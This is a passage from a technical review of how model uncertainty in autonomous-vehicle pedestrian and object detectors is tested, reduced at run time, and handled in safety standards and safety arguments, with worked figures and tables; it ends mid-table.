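The estimate for fog is slightly above 5/22 because the method starts from a neutral assumption and adjusts it with the data. The sample is small, but it still indicates that the detector's recall in fog is below 65%. If recall were 65%, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 trials, assuming the 22 detections are independent. Some of the people may appear in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, so the method estimates recall there at 33% and marks the estimate as very uncertain.

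Each yes-or-no feature, such as rain, darkness or glare, doubles the number of conditions, so ten features give 1,024 combinations. At the 1% limit, checking a threshold in each would take at least 376,832 independent tests, many of them in combinations that hardly ever occur. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related conditions, which requires less data but again assumes that the network behaves the same way throughout a group. They also warn that failures may cluster in a finer category than anyone has defined, such as dark clothing at night. The earlier detector that fails on a particular jacket pattern, for example, would pass the tests in every weather condition. Herd and colleagues add that the method cannot detect failures in situations nobody has listed.

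### Simulated scenes and larger fleets

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between simulated and on-road estimates of a failure rate into three parts: the sampling error in the simulation, the sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the two settings. A simulator can produce thousands of rainy scenes in a day, but more scenes reduce only the sampling error in the simulation.

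They illustrate this with invented results. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The results meet the 95% requirement only after the developers improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%).

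The developers then run 50,000 scenarios and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval measures uncertainty about the rate in the simulator only. The rate on the road could differ by more, since the check allowed simulator and road results to disagree by up to two percentage points, more than ten times the interval's half-width. Zhao and colleagues also caution that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so it can't be used to tell whether their simulated frequency is accurate.

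Perception is especially hard to test in simulation. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* thought that a simulator good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception, which depends on many details of the surroundings and the sensors. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) adds that realistic images do not prove that a detector relies on the same evidence in real and simulated scenes. The detector might recognise simulated people by the sharp outline the graphics software draws around them, and real people by their shape. Its recall could then be the same in real and simulated scenes in ordinary weather but differ in fog, which blurs real outlines in a way the software may not reproduce.

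Testing on real roads avoids the simulator's bias but requires many miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the zero-failure calculation to a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. To show that a fleet meets this target with 95% confidence and a safety factor of two, it would have to drive about 844 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need about 20 months.

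Those miles count as evidence only while the failure rate stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates can change that rate, and a retrained network can fail on scenes that the old one handled. A company that releases a new network every three months would never complete the 20 months with any of them. It could carry over some of the evidence, but only with an argument that the new network is no worse than the old one.

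Test cars also drive most of their miles in common situations. Uber's cars, for example, had made roughly 50,000 trips along the route of the Tempe crash. Zhao and colleagues show that random driving finds some failures faster, while deliberately chosen scenarios find others faster. Suppose a failure occurs in only one of 100 types of scenario. A team that tests all types equally spends 1% of its tests on that type. If the type makes up 0.01% of ordinary driving, the team encounters it 100 times as often as a car on the road would. If it makes up 10%, the car encounters it ten times as often as the team does.

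Even when a failure occurs during driving, developers may not notice it. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement and drives past without contact, the trip looks the same as if the car had detected them.

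## What a vehicle can do when its perception may be wrong

Developers have to plan for perception errors that no test has revealed. Gansch and Adee sort the methods into four groups, adapted from an older scheme for handling faults. Prevention keeps uncertainty out of the design, for example by restricting the ODD. Removal reduces it through analysis during development or observation after release. Tolerance lets the car drive safely despite it, with redundant sensors or components that report how uncertain their outputs are. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, which helps the manufacturer decide whether to release the car.

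Prevention and removal can reduce model uncertainty by changing what engineers know about a network's decisions or how much they need to know. Tolerance only limits the harm from a wrong decision, and forecasting only estimates the uncertainty that remains.

### Narrower conditions and simpler designs

Gansch and Adee would try prevention first, because it makes other measures unnecessary. Narrowing the ODD doesn't change the network, but it reduces the number of scenes whose outcome engineers have to predict.

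A simpler design can handle some tasks without the network. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) notes that adaptive cruise control already measures the distance to the car ahead by radar. A car therefore needs no trained network for that measurement.

Engineers can also divide a broad ODD into small regions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe following distance on an icy hill is very different from that on flat, dry road. Few people would want a car that always kept the longer distance. The paper therefore proposes "micro-ODDs", regions so strictly bounded that engineers can prove a driving rule safe in each. The car may still select the wrong region. If a camera network decides whether the road is icy, that selection is again subject to model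 uncertainty.

### Analysis, field observation and retraining

During development, a safety analysis can show which kind of knowledge is missing. Gansch and Adee give the example of a classifier for cars and pedestrians. If developers are unsure how well it handles those two classes, they need more observations, but if they are unsure about objects outside those classes, they need to study the roads more widely and extend the perception model.

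After release, engineers can collect events that their models did not predict and use them to update the software. Like any retraining, the update can introduce new errors.

Gansch and Adee consider tolerance necessary for unforeseen situations, but write that it can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty because developers can only build in what they know. They find removal during use better suited to such uncertainty. The two positions are compatible if a car can handle some unforeseen situations safely without recognising them. For example, a car that brakes for any solid object in its path can brake for a mattress without having a class for mattresses. Field observation helps only after some car has encountered such an object.

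### Uncertainty wrappers

A car can tolerate a doubtful output only if it has an estimate of how doubtful that output is. An uncertainty wrapper computes this estimate outside the network, from the conditions in which the network is running. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's parts.

Developers first list quality factors, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree then uses these factors to divide the data into groups, such as "heavy rain, clean lens", that have different error rates. Developers count the network's errors in each group on separate data that represents the intended conditions. They use each count to calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate at a stated level of confidence. A second model estimates the chance that the car has left its intended scope, for instance from its GPS position,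 and the wrapper combines this estimate with the error limit.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), every group contains at least 200 samples and the confidence level is 99.9%. Even if the network made no errors on 200 independent samples, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or 3.4%. To state an uncertainty of one in a million at the same confidence level, a group would need about 6.9 million independent samples without an error.

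Such numbers are hardest to collect for the conditions that affect accuracy most because, as Kläs notes, these conditions may be rare in a representative sample. The tree also gives every image in a group the same estimate, so it cannot account for a feature that nobody listed, such as the checked jacket in the earlier example.

### Four ways to handle a doubtful value

Groß and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and Bosch, studied what a car should do with such an estimate. In their example, one vehicle closely follows another, and the safe gap depends on how hard the leader can brake. Its braking depends on the friction between its tyres and the road, which a trained model estimates. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because the leader could stop sooner than expected. Without an estimate, the follower must assume the highest possible friction, 1.1.

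An "uncertainty supervisor" receives one friction value and its uncertainty, meaning the estimated probability that the value is too low. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with 1.1. A "safety margin selector" receives the uncertainty for every possible value and picks a value high enough that its uncertainty is acceptable. Each also has an adaptive version whose threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, this threshold was one in 100,000 when a driver was watching and one in a million otherwise.

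| Design | Average safe gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average safe gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest friction always assumed | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design shortens the gap by 29% with the fast reaction time and 13% with the slow one. Most of the gain comes from passing on the whole distribution, and little from adapting the threshold.

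The simulation assumes that the uncertainties are exactly right, because the software calculates them from the same distributions that describe the friction. A wrapper with 200 samples per group could never give an uncertainty below 3.4%, so a supervisor with a threshold of one in a million would always fall back on 1.1, and the gap would stay at 14.67 metres. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat errors that persist over time or affect several components at once.

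### Safe in every scene that remains possible

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting in recklessly. No collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, but this guarantee assumes perfect perception. *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty-Aware Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and Intel, extends the rules to uncertain perception.

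Engineers choose a confidence level, and the perception system reports a set of states that contains the true one with that probability. A speed of 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s becomes the interval from 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence, or from 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. A doubtful class becomes a broader one that covers the alternatives. The car may then take only actions that are safe in every state in the set. In symbols,

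Safe(S) = ⋂ Safe(s) over all states s in S,

where Safe(s) is the set of actions that RSS permits in state s.

This also helps to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Czarnecki calls a misperception irrelevant to safety if the true state and the reported state permit the same actions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how testers can apply this idea by checking whether actions that seem safe in the perceived scene are also safe in a reference description of the real one.

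### A car or a cyclist ahead

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s behind something that moves at 8 m/s, and its detector gives a probability of 0.7 for a cyclist and 0.3 for a car. The safe distance under RSS is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its greatest possible acceleration during that time, and b the braking it can rely on. The object ahead has speed u and can brake at up to B. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a and 5 m/s² for b, the first three terms total 17.35 metres. A car ahead might brake at 8 m/s² and a cyclist at 4 m/s².

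| Object ahead | Speed | Its shortest stopping distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 8 m/s | 8.00 m | 9.35 m |
| Car | 8 m/s | 4.00 m | 13.35 m |
| Cyclist | 6 to 10 m/s | 4.50 m | 12.85 m |
| Car | 6 to 10 m/s | 2.25 m | 15.10 m |
| Anything that could stop at once | Any | 0 m | 17.35 m |

A planner that accepts the more likely class keeps 9.35 metres, which is 4 metres too short if the object is a car that brakes hard. Under PURSS, the planner has to keep 13.35 metres, because that is safe for both classes. If the speed is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the distance at 95% confidence rises to 15.10 metres. At a risk of one in a billion, the speed interval extends about six standard deviations on each side, if the errors follow a bell curve. The safe distance then rises to 17.10 metres, almost what the car would keep from an object that could stop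 instantly.

This protection works only if the set contains the object's true class. If the object ahead were a car, but the detector gave "cyclist" a probability of 99.999% and engineers required 99.99%, the set would contain only "cyclist" and the planner would again keep 9.35 metres. The rule therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities, but even corrected confidence scores became much less accurate on damaged images.

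Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, instead limit the probability that the car keeps a shorter distance than it would need with full knowledge. If the speed is known, any limit below 30% would require 13.35 metres here, while a limit of 40% would allow 9.35 metres.

Czarnecki and Salay want engineers to state safety requirements for perception in terms of its uncertainty, and Czarnecki's slides derive such requirements from PURSS. Under these requirements, the system must always be able to establish whether something obstructs the lane with a risk of one in a billion. It may take a risk of one in 10,000 when it decides whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a static object, and it has to meet that level only 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the car has to act more cautiously. Czarnecki concedes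 in the slides that engineers cannot currently assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and he sees its use in anticipating risks earlier.

### Unknown kinds of object

A broad class such as "lane obstruction" can cover an object that nobody listed, if the detector reports something. If it reports nothing, there is no score to compare with a threshold and no speed to widen into an interval, so PURSS permits the same actions as on an empty road.

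The other run-time measures have the same weakness. A wrapper responds to rain or darkness but not to a strange object in good light. The members of an ensemble may all miss the object. A novelty detector could flag the image, but Czarnecki's slides describe such detection as far from useful in practice. Radar or lidar may still detect any solid object. If the car treats that object as able to stop at once, the car has to keep the full distance of 17.35 metres.

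### Does knowing about the uncertainty help?

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a driving program makes good use of a warning that its perception may be wrong. In the simulator CARLA, the program had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that braked periodically, and it could only accelerate or brake. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and for finishing, and penalties for colliding, starting too late or taking too long.

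Each agent saw a small map of the road from above. One agent trained with complete maps, another trained with maps from which the team had removed some vehicles without warning, and a third trained with such maps and a signal that identified exactly which vehicles were missing. The team tested each agent 60 times per condition. In the mixed condition, the missing vehicles changed during the drive.

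| Vehicles missing from the map | Trained on complete maps | Trained without the signal | Trained with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% finished | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest one ahead | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both ahead | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixed | 0% | 58% | 33% |

In the mixed condition, the agent with the signal braked in 57% of its steps, against 70% for the agent without it, and followed the vehicle ahead at 29 metres instead of 38. It also adjusted its distance when the signal changed. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that it adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster. But in every condition in the table, it finished less often than the agent without the signal. Its runs in the mixed condition were shorter in time and distance, so many of the additional failures were probably collisions.

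The result is at most weak evidence that warnings do harm, because the comparison uses one selected agent for each kind of training, and a different random seed might have changed their ranking. It does show that an agent given a correct warning must still learn to respond well. The warning signal was also better than any real one could be, because a system that could identify which vehicle was missing from its map would already have detected that vehicle.

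Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. They tested one planner with forecasts from each of two nearly identical programs that predict how other road users will move. Only one of the programs can take class probabilities as input. The planner drove more smoothly and coped better with complex scenes when it used that program's forecasts, and it sometimes swerved sharply when it used the other's. However, the driving data behind these tests contains no class probabilities, so the benefit may not come from passing on uncertainty about the class.

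Planners can also include uncertainty when they score a path. *SUPER-AD* (2025) gives each point on the road the score p(1 − H) + 0.5H, where p is the estimated probability that the car can drive there and H is the uncertainty, from 0 to 1. The path's score is the lowest score of any point on it. When H is 0.5, a point with p = 0.9 scores 0.70, which makes the planner more careful. But a point with p = 0.1 scores 0.30, so uncertainty also makes the planner less careful around a probable obstacle.

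### One score for model, data and environment

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines several sources of uncertainty in a Bayesian network for a self-parking car. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and traces its possible causes in a fault tree. Each event in the tree becomes a variable in the Bayesian network.

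The spread of outputs from Monte Carlo dropout describes the model, and the share of training samples that show relevant scenarios describes the data. Weather, lighting and speed describe the environment, and a further part covers how adequate the tests were. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions. If they detect rain, the software sets the weather variable to "rainy" and recalculates the probability that the detector is working acceptably.

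This can catch a combination that no single measure would, such as a moderately uncertain output in rain that the training data hardly covers. The score depends heavily on probability tables that experts fill in at first, although simulation or driving data can refine them later. The share of relevant samples is a crude measure, since a thousand nearly identical scenes would raise it as much as a thousand different ones. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the calculation in CARLA but do not measure whether it makes the car safer.

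### Sensors and networks that fail together

Redundancy has much more potential than any uncertainty estimate. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Engineers could then test each network against the one-in-a-thousand limit. About 3,700 error-free tests per network would be enough at 95% confidence, instead of three million for the whole system, according to the formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021).

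Researchers found that two networks' errors were far from independent, with a correlation close to 0.6 even when the networks differed in design, training data and starting weights. If each network has an error rate p and their errors have a correlation r, the probability that both fail is p² + rp(1 − p). If p is one in 1,000 and r is 0.6, this probability is about six in 10,000, or 600 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

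Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the savings in testing. All the experiments used small pictures of digits, letters and everyday objects. The figure of 0.6 may therefore not apply to rare errors in a car with camera, radar and lidar, but a manufacturer still cannot simply assume independence.

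Older software had a similar problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* cites studies of conventional programs in which diversity helped, but usually much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The paper adds that it matters whether two channels fail in the same way. A vehicle can respond to the conflict when one network reports a cyclist and the other a car, but it has no conflict to detect when both wrongly report an empty road. Gansch and Adee suggest representing a shared cause, such as common training data, as one variable that influences both channels, so that the analysis does not count their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

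### Needless braking and withheld objects

A car with two detectors also needs a rule for disagreements. If it brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but responds to the false alarms of both. Waiting for both to agree reduces needless braking, but the car then misses anyone whom either detector misses. Developers can guard too strongly against false alarms, as Uber did with the one-second delay in the Tempe crash.

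Caution can make a car slow down unnecessarily even when the object it detects is real. In the braking example, a car 12 metres behind a real cyclist would slow down under PURSS, although 9.35 metres would be enough. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that more caution may slow the car's progress and leave the trade-off to later work. According to Czarnecki's slides, RSS already makes cars more conservative than human drivers, for example when merging.

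*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden by checking whether an uncertainty affects the plan. The software generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each, and estimates how much better the plan would be if the true version were known. The car queries a larger model in the cloud only if the estimated gain is large enough. In the CARLA simulator, this halved unnecessary queries and raised the success rate by more than 6%, compared with querying at fixed intervals. Confident errors near the car's path remain dangerous because the software compares only versions of the scene that the perception output makes plausible.

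The opposite mistake is to treat a doubtful detection as no detection. In Patel and Jung's tests, strict thresholds withheld most of the correctly detected cars from the planner. Groß and colleagues' supervisor avoids this mistake by replacing a doubtful friction value with the most dangerous one. For a doubtful pedestrian, the worst case is that something is in the road, so a comparable design would keep the object and treat only its class as unknown, although the car would then brake more often for shadows and plastic bags.

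### Estimating what remains before release

Developers still have to forecast how many errors will get past all these measures. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that perception is safe enough. They started from the German figure for 2019, at least 250 million kilometres driven per traffic death. Under their most favourable assumptions, developers would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them by hand at the minimum wage would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but developers would then have to test it for errors too.

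The share of unknown objects is even harder to estimate. A manufacturer could replace Gansch and Adee's guess of 10% with a count of the unlisted objects that its test cars encounter, and check whether new kinds become rarer as the cars drive more miles. That count would omit any object that neither the car nor the people reviewing the recordings noticed.

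## How safety standards and safety arguments treat model uncertainty

Even a good estimate of the remaining errors doesn't show that a car is safe enough to release. Manufacturers therefore combine test results, design measures and monitoring plans into a safety argument, a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape these arguments: ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

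### ISO 26262 and faults

The current, second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO is preparing a third. Engineers who follow it rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could control it. These three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Low-risk combinations get the rating QM, for "quality management", instead of a level. A potentially fatal event in a frequent situation gets D if it is hard to control and B if it is easy.

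For a pedestrian detector, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a loose camera cable, a programming mistake or a memory error that alters a weight, but it offers little help when a network runs its released weights correctly and still misses someone. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. At this level, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. They object that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and measure their distance to within one metre, for example, intensive testing will always find violations. Engineers can make these rarer, but they can never be certain that the next combination of conditions will not cause another.

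ISO 26262 also takes the specification as given. If the specification does not mention potholes, the analysis will not identify driving too fast over one as a malfunction.

### ISO 21448 and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills both gaps. It covers insufficiencies of specification, such as SMIRK's requirements, which address only upright pedestrians, and insufficiencies of performance, such as a network that fails on a particular jacket pattern. In these examples, the triggering conditions are a person lying down and the jacket.

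The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Engineers search for unknown unsafe scenarios and, when they find one, change the system or restrict its use to make the scenario safe. The jacket pattern is in the unknown unsafe area until someone discovers the failure. The street performer on stilts in the earlier example was in the unknown safe area, because the network correctly reported the performer as a pedestrian.

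Model uncertainty makes it hard to assign scenarios to these areas. Engineers who discover the jacket failure do not know whether striped jackets or checked umbrellas cause the same failure, because they cannot read the rule that produced it. Retraining can also move a scenario from the known safe area to an unsafe one, and developers will not notice unless they test that scenario again.

A component can require a risk assessment under ISO 21448 even if it has no integrity level under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver-assistance feature for hands-free driving on motorways. The perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. The team at Qualcomm, a chip maker, rated this event QM, which means no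 integrity level, because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the event could injure someone and drivers might not always be able to control it.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and trained networks

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the other two. It appeared in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of an AI model, which produces predictions or inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This includes every trained network and excludes software that only follows rules its programmers wrote. The definition comes close to the first half of model uncertainty, which is about what a network has learned in training.

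The documents that apply depend on the task. A pedestrian detector needs ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge and ISO 26262 for the rest of the system. It omits ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 includes robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness among the safety-related properties of models. Generalisation and predictability are the most directly relevant to what a network will decide in operation. A related technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, adds confidence and domain shift for automotive cameras. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the existing documents do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

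Developers have to turn these properties into measurable requirements. For software that checks whether a car is on a suitable road, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. Accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the camera image is noisy or the satellite position is off by five metres. It must also differ by no more than two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads. This last requirement guards against a network that meets its target in only part of the input space, but it covers only the conditions that engineers have listed.

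The requirements also have to fit the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so the target would be met only if at most one in a thousand of these errors caused an undesired event. The team presents its requirements as a proof of concept and would tighten them if validation showed too much risk.

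ISO/PAS 8800 requires monitoring after release and a new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into operation. A retrained detector therefore needs its own approval.

### What the law adds

ISO documents are voluntary, but Nolte and colleagues point out that product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, is binding for some Level 3 systems. It prohibits the active system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Model uncertainty makes "foreseeable" difficult to apply. A manufacturer may be unable to foresee that a trained detector will fail on a particular jacket pattern, but it can foresee that the detector will have some failures of this kind.

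The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires robustness, transparency and human oversight in high-risk AI. These requirements apply to cars only indirectly, because the Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of its direct duties and obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.

ISO/TS 5083 is a newer technical specification for automated driving as a whole. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as bringing together the approaches of the other ISO documents for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A Level 4 vehicle does not need a driver to take over within its operational design domain (ODD).

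### The missing step from vehicle to network

Engineers have to work out how often a detector may miss a pedestrian if the whole car is to be acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this step is already done, since its process starts after engineers have analysed the vehicle and assigned safety requirements to the AI system. Nolte and colleagues criticise it for demanding traceability between the vehicle and AI-system levels without explaining how to achieve it. Werling and colleagues add that ISO 21448 recommends breaking a vehicle's acceptable risk down into component targets but is vague about how to do so.

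The gap matters less when a driver supervises the car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose steering force is limited so that the driver can correct most of its mistakes. An acceptable rate might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check on the road. Without a supervising driver, the acceptable rate is far lower, and safety depends much more on the perception system.

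Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to connect the two levels. In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames per second. In simulations, interrupting the braking for five frames caused a crash in the worst case. The tracking software retains a missed object for nine frames, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

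The team then divides the rate of such hazardous misses over perception conditions, which affect how well the detector works but not how the car moves. In symbols,

P(M|S) = Σ P(M|S, Cⱼ) P(Cⱼ|S),

where M is a hazardous sequence of misses, S is the approach to a stopped car, and Cⱼ is one of the conditions. The example has two conditions: crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all others. To be cautious, the team used upper limits at 99% confidence for the miss rates and the shares of scenes.

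| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate per frame | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Hazardous misses per 100,000 approaches | 1.15 | 206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution per 100,000 approaches | 1.1 | 8.9 |

The two contributions add up to about 10 hazardous misses in 100,000 approaches, or one in 10,000. The team assumes that there is one approach every 500 metres and, cautiously, that every hazardous miss ends in a crash. The limit therefore allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too many for a real car.

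Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, even though the detector missed a smaller share of crowded frames than of uncrowded ones. The limit for crowded scenes is high because only 67 frames were crowded. If there had been as many crowded frames as uncrowded ones, and the measured miss rate in crowded frames had stayed the same, crowded scenes would have had the lower limit. Developers can therefore use the decomposition to see where more testing would help most.

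Its weak point is the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If the detector misses one kind of car in every frame, and one stopped car in 1,000 is of that kind, the average miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. But 100 in 100,000 approaches then involve a hazardous miss, which is ten times the calculated limit.

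When developers retrain or replace the detector, the structure of the calculation stays the same, so they only need to measure the miss rates per frame again. However, a new network may fail under conditions that nobody thought to treat separately for the old one.

Werling and colleagues use the vehicle's design to bridge the gap. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is

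p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

This hundredfold reduction depends on the three channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors are of different types (a camera, a lidar and a radar). If all three channels missed the same one pedestrian in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate. The 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian.

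### A sample argument for SMIRK

Once a detector has a target, its developers need to argue that it meets the target. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the network, managing data, training the network, verifying it, and deploying it in the vehicle. Developers work through these stages while they build the network, and each stage supplies part of the safety argument. If verification reveals a weakness, they return to an earlier stage, for example to tighten a requirement and collect more data.

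Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for SMIRK. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* has a similar set of claims, which the table applies to SMIRK's detector. They support the claim that the detector locates pedestrians to within 50 cm often enough to keep the risk acceptable, as long as the car stays within its ODD and the camera works properly, while faults need a separate argument.

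| Claim | Main evidence | Effect of model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete | Definition of the ODD, hazard analysis, known triggering conditions | Weakens it partly |
| The data is sufficient | Coverage of listed features, label checks, separate test sets | Weakens the coverage part |
| The network performs well enough | Test results, robustness checks, tests on the car's computer | Weakens it most |
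| The vehicle handles the remaining weaknesses | Plausibility checks, other sensors, a safe fallback | Weakens it strongly |
| Monitoring catches new problems | Recorded failures, rules for restricting use and updating | Weakens it after each update |

The first claim includes a description of the detector's limits, so that other parts of the car can compensate for them. Developers can define "pedestrian" and the ODD without knowing anything about the network, but they cannot list all the detector's limits because they cannot read the rule the network learned.

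Developers can directly check whether labels are accurate and whether training and test images are kept separate. Whether the data cover enough cases depends on what the network learned. Borg and colleagues could check whether training only on adults was enough because SMIRK's final test set included a child. They could not have done the same for a feature missing from every data set.

The claim about performance is based on a finite number of test images, and model uncertainty affects how reliably results on those images predict performance on all the others the car may encounter. Burton and Herd note that proofs of robustness to small changes in the input are hard to scale to large networks and still depend on a representative choice of images.

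Developers have to know what kinds of weakness remain before they can argue that the vehicle handles them. A plausibility check can reject the detection of a pedestrian floating in the air, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network missed. Radar might detect that person, but in SMIRK the car still would not brake, because it brakes only if the network also detects a pedestrian.

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so monitoring after release is hypothetical. In a real car, monitoring would reduce model uncertainty by revealing decisions that no test had covered. Burton and Herd also require that an update that improves one property not unacceptably worsen another. Negative flips make this hard to show, and developers have to support the performance claim again for each new network.

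### Judging confidence in the argument

Reviewers also need to judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim. Burton and Herd adopt a method by Hawkins and colleagues that puts these judgements in a separate confidence argument, so that they do not clutter the main one. Developers use it to argue that the stated context is valid, that the evidence is trustworthy, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence. For each point, they have to give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why these are too small to matter.

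For example, a safety argument may rely on a novelty detector to reject unfamiliar images. The argument's context is doubtful if nobody can define "unfamiliar" precisely. Its evidence is doubtful if the tests contain few unfamiliar images. Even with a perfect novelty detector, its conclusion is doubtful if most of the network's errors occur on familiar-looking images.

Burton and Herd grade such doubts on Dow's four levels, which the table applies to a pedestrian detector.

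| Level | What is uncertain | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
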